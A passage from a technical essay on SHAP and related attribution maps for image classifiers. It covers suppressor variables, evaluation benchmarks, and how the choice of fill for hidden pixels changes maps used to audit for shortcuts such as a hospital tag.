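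That last check is weaker than it looks, because the two procedures have to give the same answer when a model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each cell, as the correct function was here. A photograph classifier combines pixels in much more complicated ways. Krell and colleagues mention that an earlier study of a fog-forecasting network found large differences between maps computed at different scales.

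They recommend training several networks and comparing the maps, because maps that agreed across networks also tended to match the true contributions. This is good advice for learning about the ocean, but it needs care in an audit, where a map that differs from the others may accurately describe the one network that relies on the hospital tag. If the networks gave the same outputs on all realistic images, conditional SHAP would produce identical maps for them, and nothing in the maps would distinguish that network. Marginal SHAP can reveal it, but only if someone computes the map for the network the hospital will use, and recomputes it after each retraining.

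## Pixels the classifier uses that are unrelated to the class

Marginal SHAP gives no credit to pixels that a classifier doesn't use. A region that does get credit may still be unrelated to the class, because using pixels that carry no information about the class by themselves can improve a classifier's predictions.

### Two patches under one light

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers from each photograph, the brightness of a patch on the object and that of a patch of background. Objects of one class reflect slightly more light than average, and objects of the other class slightly less. The brightness of the object patch is therefore the lighting, which varies from photograph to photograph, plus a signal that is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. The brightness of the background patch depends only on the lighting. We measure each brightness relative to its average, so both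 have a mean of zero.

The background patch alone gives no information about the class, because strong and weak light are equally common in both classes. But a classifier that subtracts the background patch from the object patch cancels the lighting and recovers the signal exactly. The background patch is therefore a suppressor, like the blank strip that helps a classifier correct for an over-exposed X-ray.

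In a photograph with a signal of 1 and lighting of 2, the object patch is 3, the background patch is 2 and the output is 1. Since the weights are 1 and −1 and both means are zero, the marginal shares are 3 and −2. Many maps show only the size of each share, so there the background would look two-thirds as important as the object.

The −2 removes the part of the object patch's 3 that came from the light. It is not evidence that bright backgrounds are typical of the other class.

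### The same map for a spurious background

In a second collection, the lighting is constant, but photographers happened to place the brighter class of objects in front of darker backgrounds. Apart from this, the object and background patches vary independently. If the two patches are equally informative, the best linear classifier again subtracts the background from the object, this time because a dark background is evidence for the brighter class. An image with an object patch of 3 and a background patch of 2 again gets shares of 3 and −2. The marginal shares of a linear model depend only on its weights, the image and the average of each feature, and all of these are the same in both collections.

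In the second collection the background is a spurious cue, so an auditor would probably want to cover it and retrain the classifier. The first classifier needs the background, because covering it would leave only the object patch, where changes in the light can obscure the signal.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) use two causal diagrams to contrast suppressors with confounders. Unlike a confounder, a suppressor affects only the informative feature and has no connection to the label. They note that attribution methods don't distinguish between the two.

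A suppressor can still cause errors when conditions change. The subtraction works only while both patches receive the same light, so a camera flash that reached the object but not the wall behind it would raise the output for every object. An auditor who knew the background was a suppressor would therefore test the classifier under new lighting. If the background were spurious, the auditor would instead put the objects in front of new backgrounds.

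### A model with exact answers

In the patch example the background reveals the lighting perfectly. Wilming and colleagues studied a more general case in which the label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the two features are

- x₁ = y + η₁
- x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. Only x₁ carries information about the label, but x₂ helps to estimate the noise in x₁. The best linear classifier has the weights

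- w₁ = α
- w₂ = −α c s₁/s₂

where α = 1/√(1 + (c s₁/s₂)²), which scales the weights so that their squares sum to 1.

In one plotted case, c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, so c s₁/s₂ is about 1.01 and the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. Ranking the features by absolute weight would therefore put the uninformative suppressor first.

The marginal shares are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. The conditional shares are

- for x₁: αx₁ − ½αc² h(x₁) − ½α(c s₁/s₂) x₂
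- for x₂: ½αc² h(x₁) − ½α(c s₁/s₂) x₂

where h(x₁) is the noise we should expect in x₁ after seeing its value, which works out to x₁ − tanh(x₁/s₁²). For an image with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the values are as follows, rounded to two places.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 0 | 0 |
| v(x₁) | 1.41 | 0.95 |
| v(x₂) | −0.71 | 0 |
| v(both) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| **Share of x₁** | 1.41 | 0.82 |
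| **Share of x₂** | −0.71 | −0.13 |

When only x₂ is visible, its conditional value is 0, because we should expect x₁ to contain matching noise that the classifier will subtract. Once x₁ is also visible, we can use x₂ to tell how much of x₁ is noise, which changes the expected output. Shapley's formula averages over both orders of revealing the pixels, so the suppressor's share includes half of that change. If x₂ were 0 in this image, its conditional share would be 0.23, even though its marginal share would be 0.

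Conditional SHAP may be "true to the data", but it can also give credit to features that aren't associated with the label on their own, such as suppressors. It averages what a feature adds to each coalition (a subset of the other features), and a suppressor adds information to any coalition that contains the feature it corrects.

### What it takes to give a suppressor zero

Some methods do give x₂ no importance in this model. Pattern, a method from 2014, calculates the covariance between each feature and the classifier's output across the dataset. Since x₂ has a variance of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.506 with x₁, its covariance with the output is 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5, which is zero apart from rounding. M-plots show the average output among all images with a given value of one feature, and for x₂ this average is always 0. FIRM measures how much that average varies, so it also gives x₂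 zero importance.

Shapley's formula can also give the suppressor x₂ a share of zero with a different value function. Wilming and colleagues show this for a value function that credits each feature with its weight times its correlation with the label. If they instead fit a separate model to every set of features, x₂ gets a nonzero share again.

All of these methods require information about how the features vary together or how they relate to the label, which the classifier alone doesn't contain. The weights 0.70 and −0.71 define the same function whatever data it runs on. If the two noise terms were independent, the covariance of x₂ with the output would be about −0.36, and Pattern would mark x₂ as important. No number of queries to the classifier could show whether the noise terms were independent. Marginal SHAP uses the dataset, but for a linear model it needs only the features' averages.

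Pattern has the opposite weakness to marginal SHAP. In the earlier example of two pixels that are always equal, both have a covariance of 0.25 with the output, so Pattern gives them equal importance even though the classifier uses only one.

| | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue that the classifier reads and that is associated with the label | Credit | Credit | Credit |
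| A suppressor | Credit | Credit | None |
| An unread copy of a cue | None | Credit | Credit |

Of the three, only marginal SHAP follows reliance in these examples, and only Pattern follows association.

### The statistical association property

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the features that influence a model from those that depend statistically on the label. It argues that an explanation should mark a feature as important only if the feature depends on the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement the statistical association property. An attribution method has the property if a nonzero score for a single feature always indicates that the feature is associated with the label, which is not true of SHAP under either value function.

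Haufe and colleagues argue that whenever people use a map to diagnose a model, they presuppose that the highlighted pixels are related to the class. A radiologist will probably trust a cancer detector if the map highlights suspicious tissue, and may dismiss it if the map highlights healthy tissue. Comparing the map with medical knowledge in this way makes sense only if highlighted regions are supposed to be related to cancer. If a good model uses a suppressor in healthy tissue, the radiologist might reject it.

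In an example from the 2021 paper, a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A good model therefore subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who saw that sex strongly influenced the model's diagnosis might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

A spurious cue can mislead a classifier the way the hospital tag does only if the cue is associated with the label. A method that can't tell associated features from suppressors therefore also can't identify such cues by itself.

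I think this shows that a diagnosis needs information about association, but not that the attribution map has to supply it. Anyone with labelled images can test whether a region is associated with the label without using the classifier. Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of information, for instance by keeping only the features that both an attribution method and a test of association select. An auditor would do better to keep both lists, because the overlap leaves out the suppressors, and the auditor would miss the classifier's use of the camera flash.

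The property is also less useful for an audit than its role in the argument suggests. Haufe and colleagues present it as necessary but not sufficient, and a method that had it could still highlight the hospital tag as brightly as the lung.

### Does the classifier rely on a suppressor?

A defender of SHAP can reply that the classifier does use the background patch. If we raise that patch from 2 to 3 and leave the object patch alone, the output falls from 1 to 0. On this view, the share of −2 correctly describes the classifier's reliance on the patch, and the critics are faulting SHAP for not measuring the patch's association with the class. Haufe and colleagues themselves accept that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features those are.

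Haufe and colleagues challenge the notion of "using a feature" with an example they call Example B. The features are X₁ = Y − X₂ and X₂, where Y is the label and X₂ is independent of it. The best model adds the two features, so its output is exactly Y. X₂ has a weight of 1, yet the output is statistically independent of it. Haufe and colleagues add that intervening on X₂ would not affect the output either.

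Whether this last claim is true depends on what we intervene on. Let Y be 1 and X₂ be 2, so that X₁ is −1 and the output is 1. There are two ways to raise X₂ to 3:

- We can change whatever X₂ measures in the world, such as the lighting. X₁ then falls to −2, and the output is still 1.
- We can change only the number that the model receives for X₂. X₁ stays at −1, and the output rises to 2.

Haufe and colleagues' claim holds when the change is made in the world. Whether a model relies on an input depends on what happens when that input is changed and the others are held fixed, and by that standard the model relies on X₂. Janzing and colleagues drew the same distinction between the properties of an object and the numbers entered into an algorithm.

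The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of marginal SHAP, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw from a SHAP map. The classifier does rely on the background pixels, but it uses them to remove the effect of the lighting, so it would be wrong to conclude that its decisions depend on the lighting. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where a model may put weight on a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from the other inputs.

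The shares in Example B are also hard to interpret without this background. If Y and X₂ both average zero, marginal SHAP gives X₁ a share of −1 and X₂ a share of 2. X₁, the only informative feature, then appears to count against the class, while X₂, which is uninformative, appears to account for more than the whole prediction.

Wilming and colleagues, like Frye and colleagues, object to testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. The objection is reasonable as long as the features keep their usual relationship, but an auditor may want to know what happens when they don't. A flash, a tight crop or a sticker on the wall can change one patch without changing another that usually varies with it, and the error then depends on how the classifier responds when only one of them changes.

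### Shapes in smoothed noise

The same research group has built several sets of artificial images to measure how much importance attribution methods give to suppressors. The 2021 paper used 8-by-8-pixel images. The class signal appeared in two blobs on the left and an unrelated distracting pattern in two blobs at the top, so the top-left blob contained both and the top-right blob contained only the distracting pattern. Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets. They used a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features, but its average maps still marked the top-right blob. SHAP was moderately good at ranking signal pixels above the others, while the Pattern method was almost perfect when the signal was strongest.

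Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to images of 64 by 64 pixels and to neural networks. Each image contains tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
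- **Moving:** a T or an L appears at a random position and rotation.
- **XOR:** both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. In one class they match and in the other they differ.

Every task has versions with independent noise in each pixel, with smoothed noise, and with ordinary photographs as backgrounds. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes neighbouring pixels alike. A pixel just outside a tetromino then roughly matches the background underneath it, and a classifier can subtract that pixel's value to make the shape stand out.

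The accuracy figures suggest that classifiers use pixels outside the shape. In the linear task, a linear classifier reached 89.7% accuracy on independent noise when the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the image. On smoothed noise, it reached 100% with a weight of only 0.02. Smoothed noise is nearly constant across a shape, so averaging over the shape's pixels would not remove it. The classifier most likely compares the shape with its surroundings.

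Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods, including four ways of approximating SHAP values, and counted only the tetromino pixels as correct. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, they counted the positions of both shapes, because the absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other. One score measured how far the importance would have to move to match the shapes, and another measured what fraction of it fell on them.

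Three of the SHAP variants (Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP and Shapley value sampling) scored very similarly in most tests. No method was best in every test, and most did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. PatternNet, which extends Pattern to neural networks, did well on the linear task but poorly when the shapes moved. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly every attribution method in the moving-shape and XOR tasks.

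The edge detector doesn't use the classifier, so its success can't show that it describes the classifier well. The scores measure how well a map finds the tetrominoes. If a classifier subtracts the surrounding background, an accurate map of the pixels it uses would highlight that background and score lower for it. The results are good evidence against reading SHAP maps as maps of which pixels correlate with the class, but they don't show that SHAP maps misidentify the pixels the classifiers use.

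In *EXACT*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a platform that automatically scores attribution methods submitted by researchers on these and other images. They acknowledge that, for the scores to be fair, a classifier should ideally learn only from the correct pixels. They also acknowledge that in practice classifiers use suppressors too, citing as evidence the explanations that attribution methods produce. If those explanations are right about the suppressors, the platform penalises attribution methods for correctly identifying pixels the classifier uses.

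The XOR task also shows a problem with the statistical association property. Each shape is bright in half of the images of each class, so no single tetromino pixel is associated with the label. Taken literally, the property would mean that a method should not credit any pixel in these images. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting pixels that are associated with the label by construction, which is sensible for artificial data but gives no way to test pixels in real photographs. Real objects can appear anywhere in a picture, so the class often depends on combinations of pixels. But if we count association with combinations, suppressors qualify too, because the object and background patches together predict the class better than the object patch alone.

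### An attempt to correct the maps

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts Pattern to individual predictions of complex classifiers. The method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the classifier around one image, such as the one KernelSHAP produces. It then calculates how each feature varies with the approximation's output across similar training images. In a small XOR example with one suppressor, KernelSHAP gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

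PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving tetrominoes, although edge detectors matched or beat it for moving shapes in smoothed noise. It did less well on brain scans in which researchers had inserted artificial lesions. The task was to tell rounded lesions from irregular ones. The scores below are averages over the test images, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Distance from the true lesions | Fraction of importance outside the lesions |
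|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 |

Gradient SHAP placed about 10% of its importance on the lesions, and PatternLocal placed about 3%. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that PatternLocal did worse because it scored large regions instead of pixels, and many low scores across the scan added up. They suggest looking only at the highest-scoring regions, which fit the lesions better in the examples they show.

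PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with one another, as medical scans usually do but holiday photographs don't. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned PatternLocal and the other adjustable methods by comparing their maps with the true shapes on a separate set of images. An auditor investigating an unknown shortcut has no true shapes to compare with, so PatternLocal may do worse in an audit than in these tests.

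## What is put in place of a hidden pixel

Marginal and conditional SHAP are defined as averages over a whole dataset and over every coalition. Computing these averages in full is impractical for photographs, so software that draws SHAP maps tries a small selection of coalitions and usually covers the hidden pixels with a single fill, such as black or a blur. The resulting map depends on the fill as well as on the classifier, and the choice of fill can determine whether the map highlights the hospital tag at all.

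### Which coalitions the software tries

Exact SHAP values take too long to compute even when the pixels are grouped into large regions. For a grid of 49 squares, a program that checked a million coalitions a second would need about 18 years.

The SHAP library's Partition explainer gets around this by cutting the image into two rectangles, cutting each of those in two, and so on. According to the SHAP documentation, the cuts are always horizontal or vertical, whatever the picture shows. The explainer starts with the outputs for the full image and the fully hidden one. It then measures how much one half adds to the output, once with the other half hidden and once with it visible, and averages the two effects, as in the earlier example with the tag and the anatomy. It repeats this inside each half, starting with the rectangles that have made the most difference so far. When it reaches its limit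 on model calls, it spreads each remaining rectangle's share evenly over the pixels inside. The results are Owen values, which are similar to Shapley values but use only the coalitions that fit the hierarchy.

The call budget limits how finely the explainer can divide the image. If it split everything evenly, it would need 172 calls to reach 16 rectangles and 684 to reach 32, because the number of settings in which it has to try each rectangle doubles at every level. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, an example notebook, recommends 300 to 500 calls and demonstrates runs with 100 and 5,000. The explainer will concentrate its splits around a small tag with a strong effect. A tag with a weak effect may stay inside a rectangle that also covers a shoulder, and the shoulder is then highlighted too. If the same rectangle contains something that counts equally against the class,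 the two effects cancel, and the explainer may never split it.

Other software groups pixels by appearance. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses connected light or dark shapes as regions, so a white tag on a dark background could be its own region. These shapes can lie inside one another, and a pixel stays visible as long as any visible shape contains it. Hiding the tag's shape therefore has no effect while a larger shape around it is visible.

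KernelSHAP, the regression method, accepts any grouping of pixels. Most of the coalitions it samples are very small or very large, and an accurate estimate can take thousands of calls to the model per image, as Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*.

The Gradient explainer never hides a region. It takes a background image b, blends it with the image x in a random proportion t, and calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel of the blend. A pixel's share is the average, over many background images and proportions, of

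(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slope taken at the blend b + t(x − b)

These averages are called expected gradients. With a single background image, they reduce to an older method called integrated gradients.

The Deep explainer compares each network unit's activity on the image with its activity on a background image. It passes the differences back through the layers by fixed rules and averages the results over the background images. In both explainers, the background images serve as the fill. A pixel that has the same value in the image and in every background image gets a share of exactly zero.

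### A white tag under seven fills

Suppose a classifier uses only the corner of an X-ray, where one hospital puts a solid white tag and another leaves it black. Its output is 0.1 + 0.8b, where b is the brightness of the corner, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The output is 0.9 with the tag and 0.1 without it. Half of the X-rays in the dataset have the tag.

The table shows the output on the real X-ray minus the output after a fill has replaced the corner, with everything else visible.

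| Fill for the corner | X-ray with the tag | X-ray without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| White | 0 | −0.8 |
| Blur that leaves a quarter of the tag's brightness | 0.6 | 0 |
| Inpainting from dark surroundings | 0.8 | 0 |
| Corners of other X-rays, averaged | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Generator that draws the correct corner 90% of the time | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The classifier is the same in every row and uses only the corner. Except in the rows for inpainting and the generator, the figures are also the corner's SHAP values, because the corner adds the same amount to every coalition.

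### Constant colours

Filling hidden pixels with a constant colour resembles using the marginal value function because the fill doesn't depend on the visible pixels, but it uses a single image instead of averaging over the dataset. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats it as a separate value function from the one that averages over randomly drawn fills.

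With a black fill, the white tag gets full credit. The black corner of the other X-ray gets none, because replacing black with black changes nothing, even though that corner is the whole reason for the low score. Any black lettering on the tag would also get zero credit, even if the classifier could read it. A white fill has the opposite fault and makes the white tag disappear from the map.

Both corners get credit with a mid-grey fill in this example because the output rises steadily with brightness. If the output instead jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 at a brightness of 0.6, grey would have the same effect as black. The colour a paper used is also sometimes unclear. Many papers report a "zero" fill, and *Feature salience* (2026), an experiment with watermarks, does so for Gradient SHAP. Zero means black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the average colour if the software has already subtracted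 the average.

A flat patch can also add information. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) covered objects in photographs with masks that followed their outlines. They measured the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with each mask intact and again after cutting it into four pieces and moving the pieces to opposite corners. For sunglasses and obelisks, the outline helped the network name the hidden object, and the black or grey fill was also close to the object's real colour. For other classes, black misled the network, which often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse when a black patch covered the bird. Rectangular patches usually reveal less about an object than patches that follow its outline, but a rectangular patch over a tag can still reveal the tag's shape, because the tag is also a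 rectangle.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tries seven fills on each image and keeps the one that best removes the object or property in question, as measured by a separate network that links images to text. One of the seven changes every colour to its opposite while preserving brightness, which would leave a white tag unchanged. Choosing the fill separately for each image makes such a failure less likely, but the scores of two images may then measure different changes.

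### Blur

Blur is neither marginal nor conditional SHAP, nor something between the two, because it computes the fill from the pixels it is supposed to hide. If the tag is 20 pixels wide and high, and the blur replaces each pixel with the average of a 40 by 40 square, a quarter of the tag's brightness remains. A wider blur can hide the tag but may still not hide a clouded lung. The example notebook uses 128 by 128 squares, which, apart from effects at the edge of the picture, would leave about 2% of the tag's brightness but about 60% at the centre of a bright patch 100 pixels across.

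A blurred region can still contain enough information for the classifier. If the classifier recognises a faint grey smudge as readily as a crisp white tag, blurring the corner doesn't change its output, and the tag gets no credit. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that this can happen with any fill that only degrades a region, since a network can rely heavily on a feature and still recognise a degraded version of it.

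*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) gives an idea of how much information a blur can preserve. The experiment kept some pixels from each of ten photographs, either greyed out or blurred the rest, and compared a network's internal summary of the result with its summary of the original. The average similarity was 0.740 with grey and 0.918 with blur, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of the gap arises because the method had chosen which pixels to keep while the others were blurred.

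Some fills that look more neutral have the same weakness. The fills tested in *Back to the Baseline* (2025) include the image's average colour and a random shuffle of its pixels, and both use the hidden pixels. One way to avoid this, from Tokas and colleagues, is to blur random noise instead of the original image, which gives a smooth patch that contains nothing of what it replaced.

### Inpainting

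The SHAP library also offers two inpainting methods, which fill a gap from the visible pixels around it. "inpaint_telea" works inwards from the edge with weighted averages of nearby pixels, and "inpaint_ns" continues lines of equal brightness into the gap. Both are crude versions of the conditional value function, because they use only the visible pixels of the same picture and no information about what X-rays usually contain.

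If the whole tag is hidden, inpainting fills the gap with the dark surroundings, and the tag gets its full credit. As with a black fill, the black corner of the other X-ray gets none. But if the edge of a region cuts through the tag, hiding either half alone leaves the output at 0.9, because inpainting extends the white of the visible half into the hidden one. Testing the halves one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. SHAP does better because it also considers coalitions in which both halves are hidden.

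Inpainting is slow, which is partly why the example notebook switches to a blur for its run of 5,000 calls. That run produces the more detailed of the notebook's two maps, so the maps differ in fill as well as detail.

### Pixels from other images

Pasting in pixels from many other images and averaging the outputs gives the marginal value function. The tagged corner then gets 0.4 and the black corner −0.4, because the fill is white half the time. These values are a sensible measure of how each corner moves the output away from its average. This method needs many composites per coalition, so people often use a few background images or just one, which brings back the problems of a constant fill.

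The composites are also off-manifold, as are X-rays with black squares, meaning that they are unlike any image in the classifier's training data. The classifier's outputs on off-manifold images can distort its SHAP values, because the formula treats them the same as outputs on real images.

### Generated content

A generative model can replace the hidden pixels with realistic content. It learns from a collection of images which features tend to appear together, then generates a plausible completion of the visible part. The better it does this, the closer the result comes to conditional SHAP.

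That is a serious drawback in an audit. If the two hospitals' X-rays also differ in contrast and framing, a generator trained on them could identify the hospital from the rest of the picture and redraw the tag. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which a generator may restore because a snout is the most likely thing to find on a dog's face.

If the generator draws the correct corner 90% of the time, hiding only the tag lowers the average output from 0.9 to just 0.82. When everything is hidden, the generator draws a tag half of the time, so the average output is 0.5. Shapley's formula then gives the tag 0.24 and the rest of the X-ray 0.16, although the classifier never uses the rest. As the generator improves, the two shares approach 0.2 each. Reliance on the tag is therefore hardest to detect in datasets where the tag is most predictable. A generator trained only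 on untagged X-rays would fill the corner with black, and the tag would again get the full 0.8, but one would have to suspect the tag already to choose such a generator.

### Conditional maps of handwritten digits

Frye and colleagues tried two ways of estimating the conditional value function on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first uses a generator to complete a digit from its visible pixels. The second trains a separate network to predict the classifier's output on the complete digit without filling in the hidden pixels. This network receives the digit with those pixels marked by a value that never occurs in real images. Its best possible prediction is the average output over all digits that fit the visible pixels, which is the conditional value.

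The squared difference between each estimate and the classifier's output on the full image averaged 0.0448 for composites with other digits, 0.0257 for the generator and 0.0121 for the second network. The conditional value function minimises this error by definition, so a lower error indicates a better estimate of that function, but it isn't evidence that the function is the right thing to estimate.

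Frye and colleagues then explained a classifier that got 98% of the test digits right. The conditional maps clearly showed the pen strokes and a few informative blank areas. The marginal maps were fainter and more diffuse. Frye and colleagues attributed this to the composites, which gave the classifier little usable information unless most of the digit was visible.

The conditional maps are easier to read, but that doesn't make them better evidence of what the classifier relies on, since conditional SHAP would tend to credit a whole stroke even if the classifier used only part of it. Nobody knew which pixels this classifier used, so the experiment can't show which maps were more accurate.

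### Objections to both kinds of value function

Yeh and colleagues think neither kind is satisfactory. They make the familiar objection to constant fills and composites. If a classifier tended to call any picture with many scattered black pixels a dog, that tendency would affect the SHAP map for every picture of a real dog.

They object to conditional SHAP mainly because people cannot estimate it properly. If one averages the model's output over the photographs in the dataset that match the visible pixels, the only match is usually the image itself, so every coalition except the empty one has the value f(x). Whichever pixel comes first then gets the whole difference between f(x) and the average output. Every pixel comes first equally often, so all pixels get the same share and the map is one uniform colour.

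Yeh and colleagues prove that Frye and colleagues' second network would produce the same useless result if it fitted its training data perfectly. This is better taken as a warning about overfitting than as a description of the digit experiment, because Frye and colleagues chose their settings by the error on separate images and their maps were far from uniform. Yeh and colleagues also say that the generator's completions may alter the pixels that were supposed to stay fixed.

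They propose a value function that multiplies the classifier's output on a filled image by the probability of that image:

v(S) = f(filled image) × p(filled image)

A second network, trained to distinguish real images from filled ones, estimates p. Outputs on implausible images then get little weight. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that meets the conditions they set out.

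They tested it with a network that recognised 50 classes of photograph, removing pixels in order of their shares and tracking the network's output. If the output falls faster, its average is lower, which indicates a better map.

| Value function | Average output | Average of output × probability |
|---|---|---|
| Constant fill | 0.504 | 0.270 |
| Conditional, estimated by a second network | 0.556 | 0.348 |
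| Output times probability | 0.549 | 0.207 |

Yeh and colleagues' new value function did best when they tracked the product it is built on, but the plain constant fill did best when they tracked the classifier's output alone. They suggest that their maps highlight pixels that affect both the prediction and the plausibility of the picture. This is a disadvantage for finding out which pixels a classifier relies on. A classifier that gave every image the same positive score would still get a map with bright regions, because hiding some parts of a picture makes it less plausible than hiding others.

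### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole grid of pixels, so it cannot skip hidden pixels. If a black square covers them, its border activates the filters that respond to edges, much as the outline of a real object would, and later layers build on those responses.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. As they blacked out more squares, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original subject. They changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least important squares first, so the loss of useful content can't be the main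 explanation.

A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. It works on a set of tokens, so it can run with some of them deleted. When Jain and colleagues deleted tokens, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast with ResNet-50.

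Jain and colleagues examined the consequences for LIME, which also scores regions by hiding them. They made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, and the top regions agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly, but only because deleting tokens involves no colour. They also ran a better test, removing the top regions and checking whether the prediction changed. Removing the regions picked by the transformer's own map changed its prediction more often than removing those picked by a random map or another network's map. For ResNet-50, all of these maps did about equally well. They didn't test SHAP, but it also runs the classifier on partly hidden images, so we expect it to have the same problem.

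Training a convolutional network on images with missing squares helps. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out, and its own LIME maps then stood out from the others. An auditor can rarely use this remedy, because the retrained network is not the one the hospital uses.

Balasubramanian and Feizi propose an alternative, "layer masking", that does not change the trained weights. It tracks the hidden region through the network and, at each layer, pads the region's edge with averages of neighbouring values. They tested it by removing squares of the image in random order until none remained. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over the whole process, was 58% with layer masking, 24% with a grey fill and 18% with a black one.

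A transformer avoids the problem only if the hidden tokens are deleted, and this requires custom code because the SHAP library's image masker gives a filled picture to any network it explains. Deletion also works only on whole patches, so deleting a tag that covers half a patch also removes some of the anatomy.

### Comparisons of fills from 2026

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared six ways of hiding image regions from a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about pictures. As a check, they hid the entire image with each method, kept the question, and measured how far the model's answers differed from its answers to the text alone. A perfect removal would score 0. Blocking the model's attention to the image tokens scored 0.37, and replacing the tokens with an average or a placeholder scored 1.38 and 1.45. A blurred image scored 3.14. Black and grey images scored 2.72 and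 3.27, so the model answered quite differently when given a blank picture than when given no picture.

The main measure was a score, computed from SHAP values, for how strongly the text rather than the image determined each answer. Its average over 100 questions ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the fill. The order of the questions hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.947 to 0.986 between each alternative and attention blocking. These correlations are reassuring for ranking answers, but an auditor can't tell from them whether the maps highlighted the same regions, because each correlation compares only one number per question.

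Prabhakaran and colleagues tested six fills with three networks on 100 everyday photographs and 100 satellite pictures. To compute the insertion score, they start from a filled image, restore the regions from highest share to lowest, and average the output along the way, so higher is better. For the deletion score, they remove the regions in the same order, so lower is better.

| Fill | Insertion | Deletion |
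|---|---|---|
| The image's average colour | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

The fill mattered far more than the number of coalitions, although they describe their method as highly robust to the choice of fill. Going from 32 coalitions to 4,096 raised the insertion score only from 0.871 to 0.875. The best fill also depends on the score. The average colour comes first on insertion and fifth on deletion, while white comes first on deletion and fourth on insertion. Black is last on both, mainly because of the satellite pictures.

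It is hard to tell from these figures how much the maps themselves changed. As Prabhakaran and colleagues describe the scoring, it covers removed regions with the same fill they used to compute the shares, so a new fill changes both the map and the test.

Experiments with integrated gradients suggest that no fill is best for every method or network. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three fills on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score for which higher is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blur. A variant that restores coarse structure before fine detail scored highest with the zero image, at 0.345, followed by 0.325 with the average colour and 0.314 with the blur. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve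 fills and found that their effects varied between networks with no consistent pattern.

*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to simulations of physical systems, recommends reporting the fill with every map because "different baselines answer different questions". An auditor who doesn't know what colour a cue might be could compute one map with a black fill and another with a white one. For the classifier that reads only the corner, the black fill reveals the white tag and the white fill reveals the black corner.

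## Averaging a cue's effect over partly hidden images

Even with a perfect fill, a region's SHAP value can differ from the effect the region has in the image that the classifier received. Shapley's formula averages the region's effect over images in which little, some or nearly all of the rest is visible. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, write it as a plain average over the number of other visible regions:

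φᵢ = (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₙ₋₁) / n

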